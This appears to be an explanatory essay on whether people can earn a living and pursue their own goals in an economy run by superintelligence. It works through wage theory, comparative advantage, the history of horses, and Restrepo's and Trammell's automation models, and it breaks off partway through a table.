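# Whether people can stay economically competitive and pursue their own goals in an economy dominated by superintelligence

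## The promise and the argument against it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks and, with robots, at physical tasks too. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every task people can, though not necessarily better or more cheaply. Economists and the heads of AI companies disagree about how ordinary people would fare in an economy run on superintelligence. Some expect unusual freedom, because goods would cost little and each person would have very capable tools. Others expect that most people would have nothing left to sell and would live on whatever the machines' owners or the state chose to give them.

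No such economy exists yet, but AI systems already outperform specialists in some fields. Dean Ball of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) how the most advanced systems had found critical security flaws in the core infrastructure of the internet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed AI proofs of hard mathematical problems such as Navier–Stokes and swarms of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in an October interview with the podcast Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). In February 2026 Fortune quoted the view at OpenAI that early versions of true superintelligence might be only "a couple of years away".

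Even if that date holds, the economy may take much longer to follow. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found credible experts in several camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly a decade, while the "patient" expect it to gradually displace some workers and help others. The superintelligent economy is therefore a projection, and people argue about it using economic theory and the effects of earlier machines.

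### What Zuckerberg, Altman and Musk promise

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the fullest case for the hopeful view in his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*. He proposed that everyone should have a personal superintelligence, meaning a superintelligent agent that works for that person and their goals. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, which was to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole" of the output. As a precedent, he wrote that 200 years ago 90% of people grew food to survive, and that technology has since let most of humanity turn to "the pursuits we choose".

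A second, much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, followed on 10 August 2026 and added an economic mechanism. It argues that a person with a capable agent can start a business without raising money or hiring a large team, so ideas that are too expensive to try today become worth trying. Zuckerberg predicts smaller but more numerous companies and "more employment over time rather than less". He imagines one-person studios that design custom toys or furniture, and "personal biologists" who use superintelligence to formulate treatments. He also argues that equal access to superintelligence would stop any one business from outcompeting all the others, and that the finite supply of compute (the computing capacity AI runs on, including its chips and energy) would leave work for people.

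Zuckerberg expects a good transition if tools that extend individuals' abilities improve faster than automation does, and a much harder one if the laboratories that concentrate on automating knowledge work take the lead. He sees no rule that automation must improve faster, which is fair, but that is no reason to think it will improve more slowly. Meta plans to sell extra compute to the users of these agents.

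Altman also predicted, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), he and Pachocki promised everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They rejected automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous, and said people would still decide what is worth doing. But according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek* (2026), Altman thinks people will be "much busier" than they expected, because their wants grow with their abilities and they care how they are doing relative to others.

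Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, does predict a future of leisure, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*. In September Musk predicted a "universal high income" and doubted that money would matter, since robots might produce more than people could consume. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, reported those remarks and noted that Musk has made similar predictions for years while pushing back the date. Tesla's humanoid robot programme has run into difficulties.

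These are three different promises. A population that lives well on what robots produce, without needing to work, is close to what Zuckerberg calls a dole.

### How a market sets a wage

Whether farming is a good precedent depends on how machines affect wages, which a bakery can illustrate. Its four bakers make 400 loaves a day, and a fifth would raise that to 450. At $2 a loaf, ignoring the cost of flour, the fifth baker would bring in $100 a day, so the bakery gains by hiring at any wage below that. If it offers $80, a rival can offer $90 and still profit, so bidding raises the wage to about $100.

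Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal product. In a competitive market, the marginal product of labour sets the wage. All five bakers earn the same wage because the bakery would lose the same 50 loaves whichever of them left. Their wages total $500 out of $900 in sales, and the other $400 goes to whoever owns the ovens and the building. The workers' part, 56% here, is called the labour share. Economists calculate the same ratio for whole countries, as the part of national income that pays for work rather than going to owners of capital and land.

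New technology can change these numbers in very different ways:

| | Loaves a day | Price of a loaf | Daily wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 450 | $2.00 | $100 | 56% |
| Better ovens | 900 | $2.00 | $200 | 56% |
| A costly automatic line beside the bakers | 2,250 | $2.00 | $100 | 11% |
| Cheap automatic lines in every bakery | 9,450 | $0.20 | $10 | 3% |

Better ovens double each baker's output, and the price holds at $2 because the bakery sells into a much larger market, so the wage doubles. Ovens and bakers are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. In a talk that appears in OpenAI's *Making AI Work For Everyone*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said this is why an hour of human labour has become worth so much more over time. He worries that AI is becoming a closer substitute for human work in some areas.

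An automatic production line makes bread without a baker. As long as the line costs $100 to make the 50 loaves a baker makes in a day, a baker is still worth $100 a day. The wage stalls even though output has risen fivefold, and the extra income goes to whoever owns the line. Once every bakery has a line that can make 50 loaves for $10, competition lowers the price of a loaf to 20 cents, and no bakery will pay a baker more than $10 a day. Output is now 21 times what it was at the start, but the wage has fallen by 90%.

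That baker can still buy 50 loaves with a day's pay. If everything else had become cheaper at the same rate, the baker would be no poorer. But if the rent is still $40 a day, the baker cannot pay it. How much a falling wage hurts therefore depends on which prices fall with it. In March 2026 Fortune reported Altman's prediction of a "forever deflationary world", where prices keep falling, gross domestic product (the money value of everything a country produces) might plummet, and people would need other ways to measure quality of life.

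In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models the case in the last row of the table for a whole economy. He assumes that compute can perform all economically valuable work. In his model, expanding compute drives the growth of output, but however rich the economy becomes, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute that could replace the worker, which is what that compute would earn in its best other use.

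When machines took over field work, the people who left farming found jobs in which other machines raised what they could produce. *Elon Musk* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that Musk gave a similar example at the White House in September 2026. He said that buildings full of human "computers" once did calculations that a spreadsheet now does in moments, and that jobs changed without disappearing. These precedents show that fears of permanent unemployment have been wrong before. But in both cases people moved to work that the new machines could not do, and superintelligence, by definition, could do that work as well.

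### The argument in five premises

Someone who thinks the last row of the table describes the future can argue as follows:

1. Superintelligent firms make almost everything better and more cheaply than people do. (A superintelligent firm is a business in which superintelligent systems carry out most of the work and take most of the decisions, whoever owns it.)
2. So people cannot sell their labour or products at a price they can live on.
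3. Most people own little else that could bring in an income.
4. So they depend on the owners of the machines, or on governments.
5. Such dependence limits which goals they can pursue.

Some optimists accept parts of this argument. According to Hilotin, Musk expects companies that fail to adopt AI to lose out to companies built around it, which is much of premise 1. The step from premise 1 to premise 2 is the most disputed in the argument. It requires nearly every trade to meet the bakers' fate at once, and it fails if people who are worse than AI at everything can still find worthwhile work, or if enough buyers prefer to deal with a human.

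On premise 3, Fortune cited a Federal Reserve survey in January 2026 in which fewer than half of respondents could cover a $2,000 expense from savings. That measure leaves out houses and pensions, so it understates what Americans own. Still, a household that could not find $2,000 is far from living on its investments. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that as labour counts for less in production, wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots".

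Premises 4 and 5 are about power more than income. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to fight for them and pay taxes, which gave ordinary people some leverage over them. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures*, an essay of August 2026, raises the possibility that autonomous systems will soon let a state project force without cooperative soldiers or police, and draw its revenue from data centres rather than people's labour. Citizens could still ask for an income then, but they would have much less to bargain with. Zuckerberg disputes premise 2 but seems to agree on this point. He writes that hoping for an absolute power to provide benevolently for humanity has not historically led to good outcomes.

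However, he may be wrong about premise 2 without the whole promise failing. Even if nobody could make a living by selling anything to anyone, people could still be free to pursue their own aspirations, provided one of the later premises is false.

Premise 3 is false if people own enough. A baker whose wage has dropped to $10 a day but whose shares in automatic lines pay $150 a day is better off than before. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake. Whether that would make up for lost wages depends on how large the stake is.

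Premise 4 could fail even for people who own little, if what they own were enough to meet their needs. If a household robot that could grow vegetables and mend the roof cost no more than a bicycle does now, a family with modest savings could buy one and supply many of its own needs without selling anything or asking anyone for help. The family would still need land and energy. Musk's idea that money might cease to matter is a version of this argument, and it depends on his assumption that everything people need will become that cheap.

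The promise of a universal high income holds only if the last premise is false. Dependence does not always stop people from pursuing their own goals. A retired teacher on a state pension depends on a government and may spend her days painting, or campaigning against it. She can do this because the payment is adequate, comes without conditions and would be politically risky to take away. But it is risky because pensioners vote and states still need workers, who expect pensions of their own. It is harder to say whether this protection would last in a state that needed neither workers nor soldiers, and Musk's forecast of plenty does not address that question.

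### A job, a living, an income and a goal

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating four things, when a person can have some of them without the others. Having a job means being paid to work. Earning enough means that the pay covers a decent living, and people are economically competitive when they can sell their labour, goods or services at a price that covers one. Having a high real income means being able to buy a lot at current prices, wherever the money comes from. Being able to pursue one's goals takes time and resources, and some people's goals also require others to cooperate with them or buy what they offer.

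The bakery in the last row of the table could keep all five bakers at $10 a day. The town would then have full employment, but the bakers could not pay their rent. A landlord may have a high real income and no job. Someone who lives on a small pension and looks after a parent may be doing exactly what she wants. A rich heir who wants to run the town's favorite restaurant may fail, however high his income, if customers prefer the food from an AI-run kitchen.

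The promises differ in which of these they address. Zuckerberg's forecast of more employment is about jobs and doesn't cover what they will pay. OpenAI's proposal for trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay is about earnings. TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* points out that the proposal assumes productivity gains will reach wages and not only profits. Musk's universal high income is about real income, but he is not sure that it would satisfy people. Fortune's January report quotes him asking whether getting everything one wants is really a desirable future, "Because it means that your job won't matter."

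## What comparative advantage does and does not guarantee

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Superintelligent firms could do everything better than people and still have reason to hire them. Economists have known for two centuries that even the best producer can gain by leaving some of the work to others, because its hours are limited.

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the English economist David Ricardo supposed that a quantity of cloth took 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, and that a quantity of wine took 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs fewer men to make either one. Yet if it makes only wine and trades that quantity of wine for England's cloth, it gets the cloth for the work of 80 men instead of 90, and England gets the wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120.

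England has a comparative advantage in cloth because it gives up less wine to make cloth than Portugal does. A producer can have a comparative advantage while being worse at making everything. Unless one producer is better than the other by the same factor at every task, each has a comparative advantage in something. The principle also applies to individuals. In a footnote reproduced in the Mises Institute's *Articles of Interest*, Ricardo described two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is 33% better at shoes but only 20% better at hats, so both gain if he makes the shoes and the other man makes the hats.

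### A person's hour and an AI-hour

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 designs or 1,000 reports, and a person can make either 1 design or 2 reports of the same quality. The AI gives up 10 reports for each design it makes, while the person gives up only 2, so the person should make designs. If the person spends an hour on a design instead of 2 reports, the AI can make one design fewer and use the 36 seconds saved to write 10 reports. Together they produce as many designs as before and 8 more reports.

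How the two sides share those 8 reports depends on the price of a design. The person will not accept less than 2 reports for it, and the AI's owner will not give more than 10. With trade, an hour of the person's work can therefore earn as many as 10 reports instead of 2, a large gain even though the AI is far better at both tasks.

But nobody will pay a person more for a design than the AI would charge, and the AI makes 100 of them in an hour. So the person's hour is worth at most a hundredth of an AI-hour, and what that comes to in money depends on the rent of the AI:

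| An AI-hour rents for | Price of a report | Price of a design | The person earns per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.1 cents | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| $100 | 10 cents | $1 | $1 |
| $1,000 | $1 | $10 | $10 |

In every row, the person can buy 10 reports with an hour's pay, but in the top row that pay would not buy a slice of bread at today's prices.

### Smith's argument from finite compute

The economics writer Noah Smith expects AI computing time to be expensive. In his 2024 essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he reposted in 2026, he accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. In his example of a medical appointment, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor can produce only $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer,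 so the human doctor still sees the patient because using the compute for medicine would waste $1,000.

The argument works because AI needs compute and people do not. Compute will always be finite, so it will go to the more valuable jobs and leave the less valuable ones to people. Smith adds that AI would make customers richer. If income per head reached $10 million a year, they would hardly notice paying $300 for a haircut.

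Zuckerberg relies on the same point when he claims, in Meta's essay of August 2026, that finite compute will leave work for people. If people can use AI to invent very valuable things, he wrote, it will make more sense to use it for that than to automate existing jobs. He also plans to sell compute through an auction meant to give everyone "the lowest price possible". These two ideas are in tension because the scarcity that would protect wages would also make personal superintelligence expensive to run.

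Smith's claim is more conditional than his title. It requires a limit on AI that does not apply to people, and compute is such a limit only if energy alone cannot produce more of it. Otherwise the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith doubts this will happen, because chip factories are also a bottleneck. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that the jobs people do best could change faster than they can retrain. He calls the good outcome possible, "perhaps even likely", and in 2026 he added that he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

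### A gain from trade may not buy food

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett objected that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough food. He pointed out that anyone can find a job by accepting low enough pay. He thinks wages will probably fall below subsistence level within a century, meaning they would no longer cover the food, shelter and energy a person needs to live.

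People could gain from trading with AI and still end up hungry. Suppose a designer used to sell a farmer one design for $20 worth of groceries. Once an AI sells designs for a cent, the farmer will not pay the designer more than that. The designer can now buy more AI-written reports than before but far less food. Ricardo compared how a country does when it trades with how it does when it supplies itself, not a seller's income before and after a cheaper rival arrives.

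Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, illustrated this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) with the example of selling a billionaire an Oreo for $77. The billionaire will buy it only if he values it at more than $77 and can't get one for less from anyone else.

Defenders of the principle mostly concede this. A May 2026 Econlib article argues that scarce compute will keep people in work, but acknowledges that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. Smith replies that a much richer society would pay more for human work, which is plausible if AI-hours stay expensive. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues instead that wages are only one source of income and that living standards could rise while wages collapse. That may be true, but making this argument means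 giving up the claim that people could live by working.

### Owners can add copies of the AI

Ricardo's account of comparative advantage assumes that each country has a fixed number of workers. A reader of Maxwell Tabarrok's *What about the horses* (2025) objected that AI is different, because producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another AI takes about 20 minutes. If owners can keep adding copies, the price of renting an AI for an hour may fall, and human wages may fall with it.

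Readers raised a similar objection to Smith, saying he did not understand how cheap compute would get. He replied that comparative advantage still matters however great the abundance. More AI produces more wealth, he argued, and richer people want more from AI, so AI's opportunity cost keeps rising.

He is right that the cost never reaches zero, but it could still be very low. The rent of an AI-hour depends on the least valuable job still worth giving to an AI, however valuable the best jobs are. Water is cheap in a rainy country, even though people need it to live, because the last bucketful goes to washing the car. Owners will keep adding machines as long as the rent exceeds the cost of building and running them. If that cost is $1 an hour and nothing holds up construction, competition will bring the rent down to about $1, even if some AI-hours go into fusion reactors worth billions. The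 designer is then back to a cent. Restrepo finds the same ceiling on wages for a whole economy.

So Smith needs a bottleneck that lasts. The Econlib article suggests the size of atoms. The cost of running an AI system at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell 280-fold in two years, but transistors can become only about 140 times denser before their gates are a single carbon atom wide. However, a limit on density is not a limit on price. Chips did not become 280 times denser in those two years, so most of the saving must have come from something else.

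More recent figures also count against Smith's argument. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, or billions of more economical ones. To replace a worker, a firm needs only a system good enough for that worker's job, and the cost of such a system can keep falling even though the best systems may stay expensive for a long time. Even if compute stays scarce, each job may need less of it over time. If better software let the AI make 1,000 designs an hour instead of 100, the person's hour would be worth a thousandth of an AI-hour, and the wage would fall unless the rent on an AI-hour rose tenfold.

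### Dealing with people has a cost

The example so far assumes that the AI's owner can easily hire the designer. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, points out that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person, even without counting the time needed to find the right person and agree on a price.

In the design example, hiring the person saves 36 seconds of AI time. If the AI spends 40 seconds explaining the work and fixing mistakes, the owner loses by hiring the person, even if the person works for free. People may also waste expensive materials. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compared human workers to a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 of ingredients, and asked at what price you should accept the offer.

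Poor quality can also rule people out because several poor appointments cannot always replace one good one. Suppose the best alternative use of the compute in Smith's medical example were a $50 job. An AI appointment worth $1,000 to the patient would then cost about $50. The human doctor's appointment is worth $200 to the patient, so the doctor could not compete even by working for free.

One reader defended Smith against this by arguing that AI would be so busy with fusion, quantum computing and curing diseases that diverting it would be enormously expensive, so people would accept slower and worse human work because it was cheap. That answers the point about quality if AI-hours are that expensive, but it doesn't help much with supervision. When an AI has to supervise the work, a higher price for AI time raises the cost of supervision and the value of the time saved by the same proportion,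 so using 40 seconds of AI time to save 36 is a loss whatever the price. People would do better in jobs that need little checking, or where another person gives the instructions.

### The resources that keep people alive have other uses

Yudkowsky argues that the arithmetic of trade assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. But a person needs food and somewhere to live, and whoever controls those resources could use them for something else. The designer needs an eight-hour day to make 8 designs, while the AI needs less than five minutes. If the resources that keep the designer alive for a day could instead run the AI for five minutes, whoever controls them would get more designs by running the AI. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas. The settlers could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but that did not make trade more profitable than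 taking their land.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that Ricardo assumed both countries could refuse to trade and live on what they made themselves. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted to divide work efficiently between cloth and wine, but he would have decided whether the Portuguese gained anything from it.

Ricardo noticed that moving resources could change the result. He wrote that if capital and labour could leave England freely, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off if both the wine and the cloth were made in Portugal. Cloth-making stayed in England partly because investors were reluctant to send their money abroad, a feeling he said he would be sorry to see weakened. An investor choosing between a workshop that employs people and a building full of AI chips has no such reluctance to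 put money into the chips.

Property rights are one answer. Someone who owns a field can refuse to sell it, or sell it at a high price and live on the money, but a tenant can do neither. Smith relies on governments, which he expects to limit AI's use of energy or tax its owners before people starve. His own examples are not very encouraging. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* notes that by this stage the defence of human work depends on politics rather than economics, which seems right. Governments might well protect people, but Ricardo's principle does not guarantee that they will.

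### What happened to horses

Horses show how this can go wrong, although for decades after the railways arrived they seemed to show the opposite. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million by 1920, according to Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026).

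The internal combustion engine then took over nearly all of the horse's jobs, and by 1960 the American horse population was 85% below its peak. Horses still had a comparative advantage, as the essay on horse employment shows with an example. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if the profit on those 10 ton-miles is less than the cost of keeping the horse for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

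Cheaper food was not enough to save the horses. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time probably did not get cheaper in the same way. The bakers, who had cheap bread but a $40 rent, faced a similar problem. Farmers often kept their old animals out of kindness after buying a tractor, even when it made no economic sense. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only 6% went to inspected slaughterhouses.

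Tabarrok stresses that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. He also argues that AI will not be a perfect substitute for people, because it will not beat them by the same factor at every task. But being imperfectly substitutable does not guarantee a good wage. The tractor in the example is an imperfect substitute for the horse, since it is 5 times as good at ploughing and 10 times as good at hauling. The AI that makes designs and reports is also an imperfect substitute for the person who works beside it, and that person may still earn a cent an hour. Tabarrok accepts that higher wages are not certain, because AI could make the things people produce so abundant that their prices fall faster than people's productivity rises.

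People can also retrain. Tabarrok expects many of them to run research laboratories or firms staffed by AI. That is a good answer if machines can do only some jobs, but a superintelligent system would also be a better manager. Retraining would still help people find the work where they are least far behind AI. In the example, switching from reports to designs raises the value of an hour of human work from 1/500 of an AI-hour to 1/100.

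Another difference is that people are the customers. Albrecht points out that demand for human labour can fall to zero only if nobody's spending pays for human work at any stage of production. He supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy and that human labour accounts for 30% of spending on the rest. Workers would then receive 4.5% of all income. If they had started with 60%, the economy would have to grow more than 13-fold to restore their total pay, which is possible in a superintelligent economy. But both percentages are assumptions. Customers also need an income, so as wages shrank, more of the spending would come from the machines' owners, and workers would depend on what those owners liked to buy.

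In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee emphasised that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote for policies that protect them, though they added that ownership of capital is very uneven and has become more so (excerpted in DeLong 2015, *Must-Read*). These are the more important differences, because they could protect people whose labour nobody wants.

Comparative advantage proves only that two parties both gain by trading if they are free to refuse and transaction costs are low. It doesn't guarantee any particular wage. If a decent living requires $20 an hour, the designer can earn that only when an hour of AI work rents for at least $2,000.

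## What human work is paid once machines can do all of it

The rent of an AI-hour depends on how many machines owners build and what those machines can produce. These also determine the price of everything the designer buys, so working out what she can live on requires a model of the whole economy. Several economists have modelled full automation, in which machines can produce everything people consume without human labour. Because of differences in a handful of assumptions, total wages never fall below their old level in some of these models, while wages fall almost to zero in others.

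### What a worker saves in compute

In Restrepo's model, people and computers can both do every kind of useful work. The compute needed to replace an hour of human work varies by job, and might be small for bookkeeping and enormous for therapy. He defines AGI as the knowledge that makes this amount finite for every job. Compute here includes the energy and machinery that physical work requires, and the stock of it keeps growing.

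A therapist's warmth may be hard to imitate, but he argues that enough compute could make up for it. For example, a system could match a team of the world's best therapists, have perfect knowledge of the patient and be available at any hour. On his view, a preference for human company greatly raises the compute needed to replace a worker, but no job is entirely beyond machines.

Some work on the list is bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing. If its quantity stayed fixed while output grew, its price would rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. The rest is supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed quantity without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. He suggests this includes arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges, and perhaps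 academic economics.

Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside them. Suppose only people farmed, and machines did everything else. The machines would produce more each year while the harvest stayed the same, so food would become more expensive until farming was the best use of spare compute, and machines would start farming too. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage does not rule this out. When one of two trading countries is far larger, it makes both goods, and the smaller country has to sell at the larger one's prices.

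As long as people must do some of the bottleneck work, more machines make each person more valuable, as better ovens did for the bakers. Once machines can do all of it, a person who does a job only frees the compute that would otherwise have done it, so adding a worker is the same as adding a little compute. Output is then the sum of the compute stock and the compute that workers save, multiplied by what a unit of compute can produce.

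Suppose 100 people can either keep books, which would take 1 unit of compute per person, or repair pipes, which would take 10. A unit of compute produces $2 worth of goods an hour. All 100 people should repair pipes, because each of them then saves 10 units and earns $20 an hour:

| Stock of compute | Output per hour | Wage per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | $4,000 | $20 | 50% |
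| 9,000 units | $20,000 | $20 | 10% |
| 99,000 units | $200,000 | $20 | 1% |

Output grows fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, but the wage stays the same. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than its compute value, the cost of the compute that would replace them. If a potter could charge more than that, somebody would use the compute instead. Potters keep their trade because there are enough of them to keep the price of pots below that level.

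A wage fixed in terms of goods still buys the same goods when it falls in money terms. The designer's pay fell to a cent an hour when AI-hours became cheap, but in Restrepo's model compute makes the goods, so their prices fall too, and a cent may buy a week's food. Rent may be an exception, as it was for the bakers.

### Why the labour share tends to zero

Human work can save only a limited amount of compute, while the total stock of compute keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Those computers therefore match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and the stock would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match 8 billion people. But it grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and one estimate he cites puts the long-run limit at 10⁵⁴ calculations a second. At that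 limit, the brains of everyone alive today would provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of total computing power.

These figures may overstate the value of human work. That value depends on how much compute a machine needs to do the same job, so if software can do it with fewer calculations than a brain performs, the work is worth less from the start.

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, from the research group Forethought, gives a simpler version of the argument. If machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners will earn more in total than workers, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians. The essay then objects that this argument overlooks goods that buyers may want only from a person.

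Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation would raise wages in all twelve of the industrialised countries studied. In the paper's theory, however, once the labour share is below the level that maximises wages, more automation lowers them. The estimates apply to the next step in automation from today's economy, not to an economy in which machines do everything.

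### The proof that total wages do not fall

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before it. Suppose one worker in every hundred, a representative sample of all trades, moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before AGI. The zone would produce a hundredth of what the whole workforce once produced. The rest of the economy would lose what these workers had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages.

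A competitive market already arranges work in the most productive way, so no move can raise total output. This move would raise it if they had been earning less than their old pay, so they must have been earning at least that much.

The theorem is about total wages, so it allows a surgeon to lose most of her income if others gain as much. It also compares the future with an economy that has no compute. Someone who earns more today because they work with computers could therefore lose all of that extra pay without contradicting the theorem.

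The proof also assumes that compute and skill are the only scarce things. If the zone needs land or energy, it has to compete with the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of a farmer who owns her fields, but a tenant who owns no land can lose income even while the sum of wages and rents rises.

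### Gradual and sudden transitions

Wages during the transition to this economy depend on whether compute or software is in short supply. A paralegal, for example, might file documents, draft contracts and prepare witnesses. If compute is scarce, software that could do her work may exist for years before there is enough compute to make it worth using. She loses the filing first, because it takes the least compute, and her wage dips for a while as people like her move into the remaining tasks. Machines start preparing witnesses only when her wage has risen to the cost of the compute they would need, so her wage doesn't drop suddenly when she loses that last task. In this version of Restrepo's model, total wages rise throughout.

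If chips are plentiful and only software is holding back automation, firms adopt each new program as soon as it works. A worker's wage may then jump up or down whenever machines take over a task. When machines can do the last task, her wage must drop, because it included a premium for work that firms wanted to automate but could not. Until then, she might earn a great deal. Two people with equally good careers could therefore fare very differently for years, depending on which of them did the work that was automated last.

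Restrepo thinks the real path could combine the two. A given level of AI performance is getting cheaper so quickly that a shortage of chips can protect a particular office job only briefly. Office workers should therefore probably expect something closer to the sudden version.

### When more machines mean lower wages

The economist Philip Trammell examined how far such results depend on the form of the model in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). Almost any model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly lower the labour share. Total wages are output multiplied by the labour share, and economic theory alone does not settle whether they would rise or fall.

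He writes Y for output, L for labour and K for capital, meaning equipment such as computers and robots. A and B are how productive technology makes each unit of capital and labour, respectively. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, then Y = AK + BL. Another worker adds B to output, so the wage is B however many machines there are. This equation is a simple form of Restrepo's sum.

If land or another natural resource is limited, doubling both machines and people less than doubles output, as in Trammell's example, Y = √(AK + BL). Each added machine then reduces how much output another worker would add.

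He also considers Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))². Here machines can produce everything without people, but the two are still slightly complementary. If B and L both equal 1, the wage in each case is:

| Output | Wage when AK = 99 | Wage when AK = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|
| (√(AK) + √(BL))² | 11 | 101 |
| AK + BL | 1 | 1 |
| √(AK + BL) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

In every row, machines can operate without people. Increasing the number of machines about a hundredfold can multiply the wage by nine, leave it unchanged or cut it by 90%.

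Economists say that an economy has constant returns to scale if doubling all its machines and workers doubles its output. Returns are decreasing if output less than doubles, and increasing if it more than doubles, for example because a larger economy allows more specialisation. Trammell sets out what happens to wages in each case as capital becomes abundant and B stays the same:

| | Machines are imperfect substitutes for people | Machines are perfect substitutes for people |
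|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| Constant returns | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| Increasing returns | Rise | Rise |

He thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's, because only a small share of income now goes to natural resources. With constant returns and perfect substitutes, the wage is B, and theory does not determine whether B is higher or lower than what people earn now.

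In one of his examples, the human wage depends on the price of a robot. Robots do the same work as people, and both need equipment. Investors divide their money between robots and equipment so that each earns the same return. If equipment earns half of all income, every worker, human or robot, uses equipment worth as much as one robot.

Cheap robots are worse for wages than expensive ones, even if both can do everything. Suppose a person now has 4 units of equipment and earns 1. If a robot costs 1 unit, investors build robots until each worker has only 1 unit of equipment, and the wage falls to 0.5. If a robot costs 100 units, nobody builds any until each person has 100 units of equipment, and by then the wage has risen to 5.

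An average wage can also hide large differences in pay. Trammell gives a case in which machines complement one kind of worker and perfectly replace another. If people cannot move between the two kinds of work, pay may rise sharply for a few and fall for nearly everyone else.

### Capital can leave human work

With constant returns and imperfect substitutes, wages should rise. Yet Trammell also describes an economy with both features in which they fall towards zero. His table treats capital as all of one kind. In this economy it has two uses, as machines that produce things on their own and as tools for people:

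Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α (BL)^(1−α)

The share of capital that goes into tools is z. A unit of capital produces A on its own, and α measures how much human work relies on tools. Let α = 0.5 and B = L = 1.

Investors buy tools only as long as the last unit earns at least A, since that is what it would earn as an autonomous machine. With zK units of tools, the last one earns 0.5/√(zK). Setting that equal to A gives zK = 0.25/A². The wage is 0.5√(zK), which comes to 0.25/A. If the economy has 1,000 units of capital in all:

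| Output of a unit of capital on its own (A) | Capital in tools for people | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 55 | 5 |
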